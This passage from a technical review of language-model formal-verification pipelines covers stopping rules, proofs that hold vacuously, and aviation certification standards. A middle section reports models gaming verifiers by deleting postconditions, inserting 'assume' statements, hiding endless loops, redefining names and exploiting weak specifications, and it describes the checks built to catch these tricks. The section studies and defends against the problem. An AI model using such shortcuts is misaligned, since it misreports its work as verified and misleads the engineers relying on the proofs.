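If the model may also change the code, the pipeline has to show that no program can meet the specification. Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition. The task is impossible if some input x satisfies P(x) but no output y satisfies Q(x, y). For a postcondition that requires the result to be both greater and less than n, the input n = 0 is enough, and Dafny can prove the rest:

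```
lemma NoAnswer(r: int)
  ensures !(r > 0 && r < 0)
{}
```

The chosen input must satisfy the precondition, since a contradictory precondition makes the task trivial, not impossible.

*SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) automates a similar check for ordinary programming tasks, which consist of a written description and a set of tests. One agent turns the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. A third connects the two so that Lean can check whether any program could satisfy both. If none can, Lean's kernel checks a proof of this, so nobody has to take the proof on trust.

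SPECGUARD was tested on existing tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it produced a Lean proof of the conflict for 51.1 percent of these tasks, wrongly found no conflict in 8.1 percent and reached no conclusion in 34.9 percent. The highest detection rate with any model was 72.8 percent, including conflicts found by running the specification without a complete proof. On the original tasks, SPECGUARD with Sol wrongly reported a conflict in 6.0 percent of cases.

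Even with a proof, an alarm can be false because the Lean versions may not match the original text. In a manual check of 60 proofs, 52 rested on faithful translations. A Dafny or Verus specification is already formal, so a check within the same language would avoid this problem, but the proofs may be harder. SPECGUARD's tests contain concrete values, so Lean can settle each conflict by calculation, while a conflict in a general specification may need an argument about all possible outputs. Biyani and Dvijotham did not test such specifications. Failing to find a proof of a conflict also does not show that there is none, so a pipeline still needs its cap.

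### Stopping when the checker can be wrong

Many loops have no formal verifier and rely on another language model to check the work. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study when such a loop should stop. Their method, VRR-Stop, estimates how often the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. It also estimates α, the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and β, the chance that it damages a right one. If b is the probability that the current answer is right, another repair changes the expected share of right answers by

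(1 − b)α − bβ.

This is positive only while b is below α/(α + β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, the loop should stop once its answer is 75 percent likely to be correct.

Wu and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with a small model and a deliberately unsuitable repair prompt. Without repair, 70.0 percent of the answers were right. Five compulsory rounds reduced this to 11.6 percent. VRR-Stop averaged 0.72 rounds and reached 72.2 percent, which is far better than compulsory repair but not clearly better than none. In a more favourable setting, five rounds of repair did best, at 87.5 percent against 84.5 percent for VRR-Stop.

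VRR-Stop also needs a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones. It fell to 22.3 percent with a Llama checker that could barely do so. A simpler rule, VRR-Guard, kept 79.3 percent by replacing the saved answer only when a new one received at least five more of the checker's eight votes than the saved one did.

A sound verifier makes most of this analysis unnecessary. After an acceptance, b is 1, so another repair can only do harm and the loop should stop. After a rejection, the pipeline has no proof of the current draft to deliver, so trying again loses nothing as long as the script keeps a copy of the draft. The formula then reduces to α, which is never negative, so cost is the only reason to stop.

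Repeated votes help when a checker is unreliable, but one acceptance from a sound verifier is enough, even after many rejections. A pipeline can therefore reasonably rerun a failed obligation with a different random seed for the solver, in case instability caused the failure.

Wu and colleagues account for cost by stopping when the expected gain falls below a threshold. A verification team could estimate that gain from its logs as the share of runs unfinished after t rounds that succeed in the next round. This share is the right number for deciding when to stop because the team doesn't know whether an unfinished run has an easy or a hard task, although mixing the two makes it a bad estimate of δ. In SkillForge, round five verified 2 of the 17 remaining programs. If a round costs 20 cents per program, that is $1.70 per proof. Looking several rounds ahead is safer than looking only one ahead.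 Nothing succeeded in FORGE's first round, so a rule based only on that round would have stopped every run too early.

### A stopping rule for Dafny or Verus

The table combines these parts into one rule. The rule measures progress on a list of obligations fixed before the run, as Ma and colleagues do. Following Jiang and colleagues, it ranks any program that compiles above any that does not, and counts a rejected repair as a round. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and the table's numbers are starting values that a team should replace with values based on its own logs.

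| When | What the script does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before round one | Spends up to ten minutes looking for a failing input (if the code is fixed) or a proof that no program can meet the specification. If it finds either, it stops with "impossible". | Tested on conflicts between task descriptions and tests, not on Dafny or Verus specifications |
| The verifier accepts | Confirms that the specification is unchanged and the proof has no bypasses, then stops with "verified". | Follows from soundness; existing pipelines use such checks |
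| The verifier rejects | Reruns the failed obligations once with a new solver seed. | Studies have measured solver instability, but not the effect of reruns in a refinement loop |
| An invariant fails | Keeps the parts that hold together, and uses checked counterexamples to rank new proposals. | Tested separately, in similar forms, with ESBMC and Verus |
| An earlier program returns, or four rounds pass without a new best count | Starts afresh from the original task, at most three times per run. Keeps the proved invariants only if the code is fixed. | SkillForge restarts after an unchanged program, but nobody has measured the effect separately |
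| Further rounds cost too much | Stops if past runs suggest that the next five rounds would cost more per proof than the team is willing to pay. | Untested for formal verification |
| Round 20, or the spending limit | Stops with "not settled" and saves the best version with its remaining errors. | Proved to terminate, if every call has a time limit |

The limit of four rounds without progress leaves room for slow starts like the one in the sum example. A restart resets that count but not the count toward the 20-round limit, for the reason Bhardwaj and colleagues give. If the script also limits each round to ten minutes, including all model and verifier calls, a run can last at most three and a half hours.

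## Does a passed verification mean that the software is correct?

The stopping rule above reports "verified" when the verifier accepts a program, the specification is unchanged and the proof has no bypasses. At best, this shows that the program matches its written specification, which may leave out something the program's users need.

### Why a refinement loop finds shortcuts

A refinement loop keeps trying until something passes, so it also finds shortcuts that the verifier accepts. Suppose that in each round a model has a chance h of writing a valid proof and a chance c of writing one that passes only because of a shortcut. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so c/(h + c) of its successes are worthless. With c = 0.01, this is about 3 percent on a task where h = 0.3, but half on a task where h = 0.01. On an impossible task, h is zero, so every success is worthless. Extra rounds produce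 more successes but don't change these shares.

Training a model on the verifier's verdict can raise c. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a system that generates millions of Verus proofs as training data. Small models were especially prone to cheat, and the paper warns that without a filter to remove proofs that cheat, a model cheats more as training continues.

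Ma and colleagues use a score that penalizes cheating. An honest, complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0. One that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing (−1.5).

### Altered specifications and unproved assumptions

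The simplest shortcut is to change the specification. In one VeruSyn example, a model had to prove that a set containing exactly the whole numbers below some bound is finite and has the right size. The model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned both conclusions into preconditions, so it could assume what it was supposed to prove.

A model can also make the verifier accept a fact without proof. Verus has commands for this because some facts concern things outside the verified code, such as the behaviour of hardware or an outside library. In another VeruSyn example, a function had to report whether every number in a list was below a threshold. The model added an `assume` statement containing the required fact just before the function returned, and Verus accepted the program.

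Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, guard against both shortcuts with two deterministic checks. Their system translates designs from the specification language TLA+ into Verus, where agents prove properties of them. The first check compares the structure of the submitted file with that of the original task. An agent may add lemmas, but it may not delete anything or change a precondition, a postcondition, a definition or executable code. The second check searches the proofs for trust commands that the original task did not contain:

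| Command | What Verus then accepts without proof |
|---|---|
| `admit` | The current goal |
| `assume` | The stated fact |
| `external_body` | A function's postconditions, whatever its body does |
| `axiom` | A whole lemma |

A plain text search for these words can miss cases where an agent imports `admit` under another name or hides `assume(false)` in a macro. The check rejects both tricks. The agents also have no direct access to the main copy of the project. Only a separate user account, which runs the checks, can add a proof to it.

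The comparison of specifications has to cover added clauses as well as deleted ones. *AxDafny* requires every original clause to remain but permits new ones so that the model can specify its own lemmas. This rule alone could allow an extra precondition such as `requires false` on the main method, although AxDafny also has a language model review each file for tricks. Ma and colleagues reject any clause added to the given specification.

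An agent can change a theorem's meaning without changing its text by redefining a name the theorem uses. Lwin gives the example of `IsGreatest`, which Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, uses for the greatest element of a set. If an agent redefines it to mean any element of the set, a theorem about the greatest element becomes much easier to prove. His verifier therefore rejects new definitions that change what the names in a theorem refer to.

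Unproved assumptions can be made in good faith. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), which verified a doubly linked list in Verus, began with deliberately weak specifications and used `assume` for properties such as every node staying reachable. This is a reasonable way to start, but it left the key proofs informal. Anyone relying on such a result needs the list of assumptions along with the verdict.

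### Specifications that ask for too little

If a specification is too weak, a model can pass verification without altering it and without writing the intended program. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks, with a reward based mainly on the verifier's verdict. The model's average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, out of a maximum of 1. But in the accepted programs that Tan inspected, the model often hadn't written the intended algorithm.

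One task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least zero. The model wrote `result := 0` and earned the full reward. In another task, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

The difference between these two cases matters to a user, because the first program is wrong, while the second returns the right area if the formula in the specification is right. The second is a failure only as a training exercise, because the model did not have to work anything out.

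Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 score Dafny tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. He kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new training run on these, the best average reward on unseen tasks was 0.247. Part of the drop may come from removing flawed specifications, but the filter also removed easy tasks, and the new set came from a wider range of sources. Tan inspected only five tasks at each checkpoint, so his study does not show how often the model exploited a weak specification.

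Some programs pass verification without a postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published pipeline that writes Dafny and translates it into Python. The pipeline's example prompt has a method without a postcondition and lists expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the HumanEval exercises, but only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs had a postcondition. For the rest, Dafny checked properties such as termination and array bounds, but not whether the answers were right.

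Vempaty and colleagues propose a fast check for this problem, which requires at least one postcondition to mention a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted HumanEval programs passed. They point out that the check tests form rather than meaning. It rejects a good postcondition written out in full and accepts one that refers to a predicate that is always true.

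Their own pipeline enforces the check on every program, but 11.5 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8 percent on another. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but a failed test does not show whether the fault lies in the specification or in a later step, such as the translation from Dafny to Rust.

### Proofs that are true of nothing

Contradictory preconditions make every proof trivial, because no input ever satisfies them. A proof of this kind is vacuous.

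*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case from a project that translates a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The translation of an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals passed a back-translation check, which turns the Lean statement into ordinary language and compares it with the original. A later review of the proof found that two of its hypotheses contradicted each other.

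The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless new one and reruns the proof. If the proof still compiles, it does not depend on the conclusion, probably because the hypotheses are contradictory. A similar test in Dafny is to change the postcondition to `false`, which a terminating method should satisfy only if its preconditions or other assumptions are contradictory. But the verifier may miss a contradiction, so a concrete input that satisfies the preconditions, such as n = 3 for the sum function, is better evidence that they are consistent.

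A postcondition only describes what is true when a function returns, so it also holds vacuously if the function never returns. In a third VeruSyn example, a model that had to compute the running maximum of a list added an endless loop just before the return statement, and Verus accepted the code. Verus has since closed this gap by requiring each loop to have a quantity that decreases. VeruSyn had to update its data for this rule and other changes in the autumn 2025 release of Verus.

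Vacuous proofs are harder to notice in the design of a whole system. Strelbytska and colleagues tested their agents on a protocol that a group of computers uses to elect a leader. The agents had to prove that no two computers are leaders in the same term. One agent claimed this was false and described a ten-step run with two leaders. A second agent, acting as reviewer, found that the first step was impossible because the specification allowed an election to start only if the collection of messages took two different values at once.

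With two or more computers, no computer could ever become a candidate, let alone a leader. The agent then proved the safety property, but this does not show that the election works. The same specification also stated that the group eventually elects a leader, which was false for three or more computers. Requiring a proof that something good eventually happens, as well as a proof that nothing bad does, would have exposed the fault.

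Strelbytska and colleagues also removed translated theorems that Verus accepted with an empty proof. This eliminated 145 of the 6,070 translations written by a conventional program and 1,235 of the 13,608 that a language model had translated and judged provable. Some of the removed theorems may have been easy to prove rather than vacuous.

Other systems look for known patterns. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a script that searches Rocq proofs for five such patterns, including an always-false condition for writing data and a theorem about an empty set of cases. FORGE, the pipeline for robot controllers, also rejects trivial proof obligations.

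The checks around a verifier can also pass without checking anything. For example, a script that searches every proof file for `assume` will pass if there are no proof files. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks of this kind in a catalogue that had already shipped, and another 14 in their own tests. Running every check on an empty submission and confirming that the check fails would catch many of these.

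### Properties nobody specified

An accurate specification can still leave out something important. The clearest evidence comes from AxDafny, the Dafny repair system whose specifications describe correct answers but not running time.

In each AxDafny round, a language model proposes a complete file. Scripts compare the specification with the original and check for bypasses, Dafny checks the proofs, and a reviewing model checks for tricks that the scripts missed. Another model call summarizes the lessons of earlier attempts in a notebook. The next prompt contains the latest attempt in full and only a summary of older ones.

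Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the missing annotations in 725 of the 782 DafnyBench programs (92.7 percent) with up to 20 attempts per program. A single attempt without the system succeeded on 68.5 percent. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds.

The researchers also gave the system competition problems, for which it had to write the code as well as the proof. They compiled the verified programs to Python and ran them on the original tests, which limit time and memory.

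| Difficulty | Tasks | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Only 6 of the 52 verified medium programs were usable under the competition's rules. *AxDafny* gives two causes. First, slow algorithms are often easier to prove correct. For example, a program can check a list for duplicates by comparing every pair of elements. The proof is simple, but a list of 100,000 elements requires about 5 billion comparisons. Second, Dafny's sets and maps can be slow after translation to Python. The study does not measure how much each cause contributed, so some of the unusable programs might be fast enough in another language.

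None of the failures was a wrong answer, which is encouraging. But 89 of the 127 programs reached a limit, and some of them might have given a wrong answer on a test they never finished.

A team that cares about speed has to test for it or specify it. Testing the compiled program with realistic inputs and time limits is simpler. In Dafny, a programmer can also add a counter that exists only for the proof, increase it at every step and state its maximum in the postcondition. This maximum becomes another proof obligation, which makes the proof harder. Memory use and information leaks through timing also have to be tested or specified.

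Sometimes the proof is about a different program from the one that runs. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to fix a fault in a real Python project. It wrote a patch and a separate small program that modelled the required behaviour, and the verifier checked only the small program. After training, the small program passed verification for 88.1 percent of unseen tasks, but the patch passed the project's tests for 72.5 percent. The guarantee would apply to the patch only if someone verified the patch itself or proved that it behaves the same way as the small program.

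### When the checker is limited or wrong

A bounded model checker may have examined only short runs. For example, a search limited to 1,000 passes through the loop would miss the bug in the 32-bit sum function, which fails only above n = 92,681. Reports of ESBMC results should therefore include the bound k and whether the tool also proved that longer runs cannot fail. Strelbytska and colleagues note that TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, can also handle only small configurations of a system and may miss errors that appear with more machines.

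Verifiers, solvers and compilers also have bugs, and researchers have documented many of them:

- In 2011, the developers of Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers. In the verified compiler CompCert, they found errors only in parts that its proof did not cover.
- In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, but a few were in specifications or verification tools.
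- In 2020, Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su reported 45 confirmed bugs in the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4. Most were soundness bugs, which make a solver give a wrong answer.
- Also in 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that developers had found about one critical bug per year in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

A solver bug is dangerous if it makes the solver wrongly report that an obligation has no counterexample, because the verifier then accepts a faulty program. A refinement loop may be more likely than a human to trigger such a bug, since it submits many strange proofs and stops at the first one that passes.

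Compiling a verified program can also go wrong. In Vempaty and colleagues' experiment on a larger set of Python exercises, Dafny accepted 9,731 programs, but 209 of them did not compile to Python. Such failures are easier to notice than a compiler bug that silently changes what a program does.

### Replaying a proof in a second checker

One protection against verifier bugs is to have a small, independent program check the finished proof. This program can be much simpler than the software that finds the proof, because it only has to check each step. If two separately written checkers must both accept the proof, a false theorem can pass only if a bug affects both.

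For some of its tasks, Lwin's framework for Lean, FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, puts the trusted theorem statement in one project and the agent's proof in another. It exports both and checks that the definitions used in the statement match. It then replays the proof in Lean's own kernel and in nanoda, a separately written kernel.

The framework also lists every axiom that the proof depends on. Its strict rule permits only Lean's three standard axioms. This excludes the marker that Lean records for an unfinished proof and any axiom that accepts the output of compiled code without checking it. If a proof relied on unchecked output, a compiler bug could produce a "proof" of a false statement.

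This list lowered scores on VeriSoftBench. Several configurations of the framework solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 88 to 96 under the strict rule. Lwin found no case where an agent had introduced a forbidden axiom itself. The agents had used lemmas already in the repositories, and some of those lemmas were unfinished, so a proof that looks complete can depend on a gap in earlier work.

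In the best run, the independent checker accepted all 69 proofs it could check. In other runs, it accepted about nine in ten, and the rejections involved the same inherited axioms. The replay exposed no kernel bug in these tests, so its value there was precautionary.

Dafny and Verus normally accept Z3's answer without a second check. Z3 can write out its proofs, but Shah and colleagues found that this slows it down. Serbanuta and colleagues' tool translates Rust programs into Lean, whose kernel checks the proofs, but users then have to trust the translation.

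Replay also works for proofs that are too long to read. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes how experts checked the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to about 17.4 million lines. They confirmed that the theorem and the definitions it uses match the version in Mathlib, then ran independent checkers on the whole proof. Nobody had to read the lemmas in between, because an odd lemma doesn't invalidate the result if the kernel accepts the proof of the right theorem.

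### Who checks the specification?

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, new software usually doesn't already have a trusted formal statement, so someone has to write one from a description in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whom Mickus and Petkevičius cite, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formal statement preserves the meaning of an informal one.

It is easy to misunderstand small details of a formal language. In a session that Mickus and Petkevičius recorded, a model wrote 12^(1/7) in Lean to express the seventh root of 12. Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 1. This is valid Lean, so it would not cause an error.

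Mickus and Petkevičius give each theorem two scores from 0 to 4, one for how complete its proof is and one for how much of the intended claim an auditor has confirmed. They applied these scores to ten goals in a project on fast multiplication of whole numbers. The project's website marked five of the goals as proved, but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. A single auditor made these judgements, so the study doesn't show whether others would agree.

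Letting the model that writes the code also write the specification is risky. *TrustedCode* (2026), which tests a model with the verification tool Why3, found that the model fell back on the simplest specification when a postcondition was too complex for it to translate or prove. The simpler specification makes verification easier in the cases where a weak specification is hardest to notice.

Examples can reveal some weak specifications. Vempaty and colleagues recommend Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark that turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong answers. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition only requires a result of at least zero. For the list [5, 3, 7], the check would show that the postcondition accepts 0 as well as 7. Post2Exe can find only mistakes that the examples cover.

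*AxDafny* used a language model to compare the specification for each of its 250 competition problems with the original problem. The model flagged 14 specifications (5.6 percent), which the researchers corrected. One described a selection of objects but did not forbid choosing the same object twice. The researchers also tried to verify programs that always return a constant or an empty result. None passed in the 234 cases where they could run this test. This rules out the kind of specification that Tan's model exploited, but not subtler mistakes.

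The reliability of a language model's judgement depends heavily on the model. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from LeanTrail, a system that compares mathematical papers with Lean code. When Gemini 3.8 Flash reported that a claim was fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9 percent of the time, because the Lean statement was weaker than the claim. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4 percent of fully formalised claims. A model this cautious is useful for approving specifications, but people would still have to examine the many good ones it does not approve. A reviewing model from the same family as the writing model may also share its misunderstandings, as Lwin acknowledges of his own framework.

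Another method is to formalise the same requirement twice and compare the results. Strelbytska and colleagues did this when they selected tasks that both of their translators had handled. For one deliberately faulty design, the two versions were opposite claims, and agents had proved both. Neither proof alone would have revealed the problem. But both translations can contain the same mistake, especially if the original description is ambiguous.

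Most of this evidence comes from programming exercises, published designs and mathematics, where a reference answer or an earlier formal version exists. For new software, the people who know the requirements have to supply that reference. They can do part of this without reading formal logic, by deciding which outputs are acceptable for ordinary and extreme inputs. A script can then compare their decisions with the postcondition before any model attempts the proof.

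## What must be shown before such a pipeline is used for safety-critical software?

The risk from a refinement loop that may never finish depends on where the loop runs. The loops described so far run during development, where a stalled run wastes time and money but, if the verifier is sound, the unfinished program is never released. Wrongly accepting a program is much worse, because a faulty program can then reach an aircraft or a car with a proof attached. If the loop runs inside a working system or against a deadline, failing to finish is also a hazard.

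### Does flight control need a loop that always finishes?

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas and colleagues insist on "a guaranteed end to the process" for flight control. For software written on the ground, this confuses the flight control program with the refinement loop that helped to write it. The flight control program must finish each calculation on time, many times a second. The loop ends before take-off, so the number of rounds it took makes no difference on board.

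Flight control does need a guarantee about time, but that comes from a different analysis. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels et al.) describes how Airbus obtains it. For the most critical programs, engineers fix the order of the tasks at design time, then use a tool called aiT to compute an upper limit on how long each task can take, based on the compiled program and a model of the processor. The 4/δ theorem provides no such limit, and neither does a Dafny proof of termination, which shows only that the program eventually stops.

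A loop that writes software during a flight may have to finish by a deadline. Suppose a drone loses a sensor and its computer asks a language model for a new controller, which a verifier must accept before the drone can use it. Suppose there is time for ten rounds and δ is 0.6, the lower edge of the region that *The 4/δ Bound* recommends for safety-critical systems. Under the theorem's assumptions, 5.5 percent of runs would miss the deadline. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures less than about once in a billion flight hours. To reduce the chance of a missed deadline to one in a billion, the drone would need time for 34 rounds, although the average run takes fewer than seven.

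The designer therefore has to assume that the loop will sometimes fail, and give the drone something safe to do when it does, such as landing with its old controller. Similarly, an operating system that uses a model to repair a crashed driver needs a time limit, after which it switches the device off. If no safe fallback exists, the system shouldn't depend on the loop, however well the loop performs on average.

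Loops run on the ground can also have deadlines, for example when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The ESBMC survey by Dantas and colleagues describes an experiment in which a language model and ESBMC repaired up to 80 percent of the buffer overflows and pointer errors that researchers had planted in C programs. At least a fifth of the errors remained, so a team facing such a deadline needs another response ready, such as disabling the affected feature.

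Stalled runs can also affect safety indirectly, because a team short of time may add an assumption or weaken a postcondition to make a proof succeed. The checks on specifications and assumptions should therefore apply to people's edits as well as the model's.

### What the standards require

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It sets objectives for planning, design, verification and other work but leaves the choice of development method to the manufacturer (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*). The objectives depend on how much harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Flight control is typically level A. The standard therefore does not rule out using a language model as a programmer, but the manufacturer must meet the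 same objectives as with human programmers.

Engineers start from the requirements for the whole system and derive high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then source code and the executable program. They have to check each of these against the one before it, and trace the code back to the requirements. At level A, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For `if (a && b)`, this takes three tests: one with both true, one with only `a` false and one with only `b` false.

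All this is expensive. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. The formal methods supplement, DO-333, allows a manufacturer to replace some of the tests with proofs. Since a proof does not run the code, measuring which parts of the code the tests reached no longer makes sense. Four other activities take its place:

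- **Cover.** The team proves every requirement, and it identifies and justifies every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can return.
- **Complete.** The team shows that the requirements state an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- **Dataflow.** The team shows that no output depends on an input that the design does not mention.
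- **Extraneous.** The team looks for code that serves no requirement, using review or an analysis other than a formal one.

The completeness activity should catch specifications as weak as the one for Cowbell Packing in the previous section. It cannot find a requirement that nobody thought of, and Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot either. The search for extraneous code may take more work when a language model writes the program, because the model can leave functions from abandoned attempts in the file.

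A proof about source code also has to hold for the executable program, so the team must show that the compiler preserved the properties they proved. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

IEC 61508 covers industrial control systems and rates criticality on a scale called SIL. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and uses a scale called ASIL. According to Wei and colleagues, both standards, like DO-178C, require structured, traceable evidence that the software meets its safety requirements, and all three recognise formal methods at the highest levels of criticality.

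### Which parts of the pipeline need qualification?

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it removes, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The supplement DO-330 specifies the evidence the manufacturer must then provide. The amount depends on what a faulty tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, but a verification tool can only miss one. For level A software, a code generator whose output nobody checks therefore needs the strictest of five qualification levels, while a verification tool needs one of the two least strict.

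The other two standards follow similar reasoning. IEC 61508 has three classes of development tool: those that cannot affect the program (such as a text editor), those that can miss an error, and those that can introduce one. ISO 26262 classifies a tool by whether a fault in it could introduce or hide an error, and by how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error. If the process is very likely to do so, the tool needs no qualification.

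By this reasoning, the language model probably does not need to be qualified, as long as other activities fully check what it writes. Compilers are a precedent. Moy and Ledinot note that manufacturers rarely qualify a compiler, because of the effort involved. Instead, they check its output, which includes testing it on the hardware and reviewing any machine code that they cannot trace to the source.

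But those checks have to cover everything the manufacturer relies on. A Dafny proof does not show, for example, that the code follows the coding standard or contains no unrequested functions. If the model also writes low-level requirements, someone has to check those against the high-level ones. Using a model to approve a specification is verification work, so the model's approval cannot replace a human review unless the manufacturer qualifies the model.

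The verifier needs qualification because its results replace tests and nobody checks them. Exporting the finished proof to a small independent checker could reduce the work, since the checker would then need qualification instead of the verifier.

The scripts between the model and the verifier need to be divided into two groups. Some only build prompts and pass errors back, so a mistake in them wastes rounds. The others, the acceptance scripts, choose the file to verify, compare the specification with the original, search for unproved assumptions and report the result. A mistake in these can make the pipeline report "verified" for a program that isn't, just as an unsound verifier would. Keeping the acceptance scripts short and separate from everything else reduces the work of qualifying them.

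FORGE, the pipeline for robot controllers, uses about 4,400 lines of code to extract a state machine from the Java program and roughly another 4,800 to generate the input for the three verifiers. If this translation is wrong, the verifiers prove something about a model that does not match the Java program.

Wei and colleagues considered having the language model write the state machine and generating the final code from it. They chose Java partly because such a generator would produce the delivered software and would therefore need qualification. FORGE's translation only produces evidence about code that a developer can read, so it should fall into a less demanding category, but it would still need qualification if the manufacturer relies on that evidence. A regression test confirms that the translation gives identical output each time, but does not show that the output is correct. Wei and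 colleagues describe proving that the translation preserves meaning, and qualifying it, as substantial future work.

### How Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs

Airbus began replacing some of its unit tests with proofs in 2002, using Caveat, a tool that verifies C functions. Moy and Ledinot report that the method, known as unit proof, contributed to software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M.

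An engineer first writes the low-level requirements of each function as preconditions, postconditions and constraints on how data may flow from inputs to outputs. An engineer then writes the function in C. Caveat extracts the actual data flows, and the engineer compares them with the design. Caveat then tries to prove the postconditions. Finally, the engineer examines the results.

The standard in force at the time, DO-178B, did not provide for this, so Airbus needed the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative method. Souyris and colleagues report that this required Airbus to qualify Caveat by showing that it gave the expected results on a representative set of cases, and to use proofs and reviews to argue that the properties of each function covered all of its behaviour. Because the proofs were about source code, engineers also analysed the compiler's output to confirm that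 the proved properties still held there. According to Military Embedded Systems, DO-333 now includes the A380 work as a documented example.

Even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort than unit testing, largely because it made maintenance easier. But Airbus kept its high-level requirements informal and tested the software against them. Souyris and colleagues add that large test campaigns expose faults in new hardware as well as in software, so a manufacturer would want to limit how many tests it gives up.

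A language model could take over the coding step in this process without changing the proofs and reviews around it. It might also help with annotations. Dassault-Aviation used static analysis on flight control software for its Falcon jets, and Moy and Ledinot describe the critical step as finding a few extra assertions about numerical library functions. Finding them required deep knowledge of the software and the analysis method. Setup took about a person-month and then saved about as much on every release. If a model could find such assertions, the method might be worth using on more projects.

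The Airbus precedent covers only part of what current pipelines attempt. Engineers there wrote the requirements and proved one function at a time, so the precedent does not support letting a language model write both the requirements and the code.

### Qualifying a verifier that keeps changing

DO-330 is written for stable tools. According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC would need a document that defines its intended behaviour and limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving faults, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes what the tool can do may need to be qualified again, which is difficult for research software that constantly gains features.

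The survey suggests freezing one version for certified projects and continuing research on another. A company would probably have to maintain the frozen version for decades. The survey names VeriBee as a candidate, which is a conflict of interest because Cordeiro co-founded it, but the companies AbsInt and AdaCore have already taken this approach with the static analyser Astrée and an Ada compiler.

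A team can freeze the verifier and still update the language model. A newer model may write code in a syntax that the old verifier rejects, much as DeepSeek-Prover used outdated lemma names. This would add rounds of refinement without making the accepted code less safe. A soundness bug in the frozen verifier is more serious, because the team would have to find out which accepted proofs it affects and check them again with a corrected version.

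The survey's second objection is that certification standards assume a verification tool gives the same output for the same input, and a language model may not. Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the random seed reduces the variation, but the provider's infrastructure, a model update or a slight change in the prompt can still introduce some. Dantas and colleagues conclude that a combined pipeline cannot meet the requirement without further constraints on its design.

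A language model's output can vary between runs, which is a strong objection to using one as part of the verification. If the model translates requirements into assertions, for example, two runs may check different things. The objection is much weaker if the model only writes code and proofs, because the team can save the accepted files and rerun the verifier on them without the model. The model does not need to write the same program twice, just as a human programmer wouldn't.

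An unstable SMT solver can still make the verifier's result hard to repeat. The team should save the versions, options, random seeds and time limits along with the files, and avoid proofs that barely finish within the time limit.

### Finding mistakes in the requirements

None of this helps if the requirements are wrong. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes a worked example at level B, one level below flight control software. The software detects other aircraft near a drone and chooses manoeuvres to avoid them. Before writing any code, the team modelled the requirements in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches for counterexamples.

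The analyser found a case in which the system identified a collision threat but did not start a manoeuvre. One requirement did not state when a manoeuvre should begin, and another did not state which of several threats should take priority. A program could have met both requirements and still allowed a collision. The team made the two requirements more precise and added two more, after which the analyser found no counterexample. It searched only small cases, with up to five objects of each kind, so the result was not a complete proof.

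Zrelli and colleagues did not use a language model for this step, but Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) did in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*. They tested *SpecVerify* on nine aerospace examples from Lockheed Martin. In this system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each requirement first into a semi-formal description that a person can read and confirm, then into assertions that ESBMC checks against C code.

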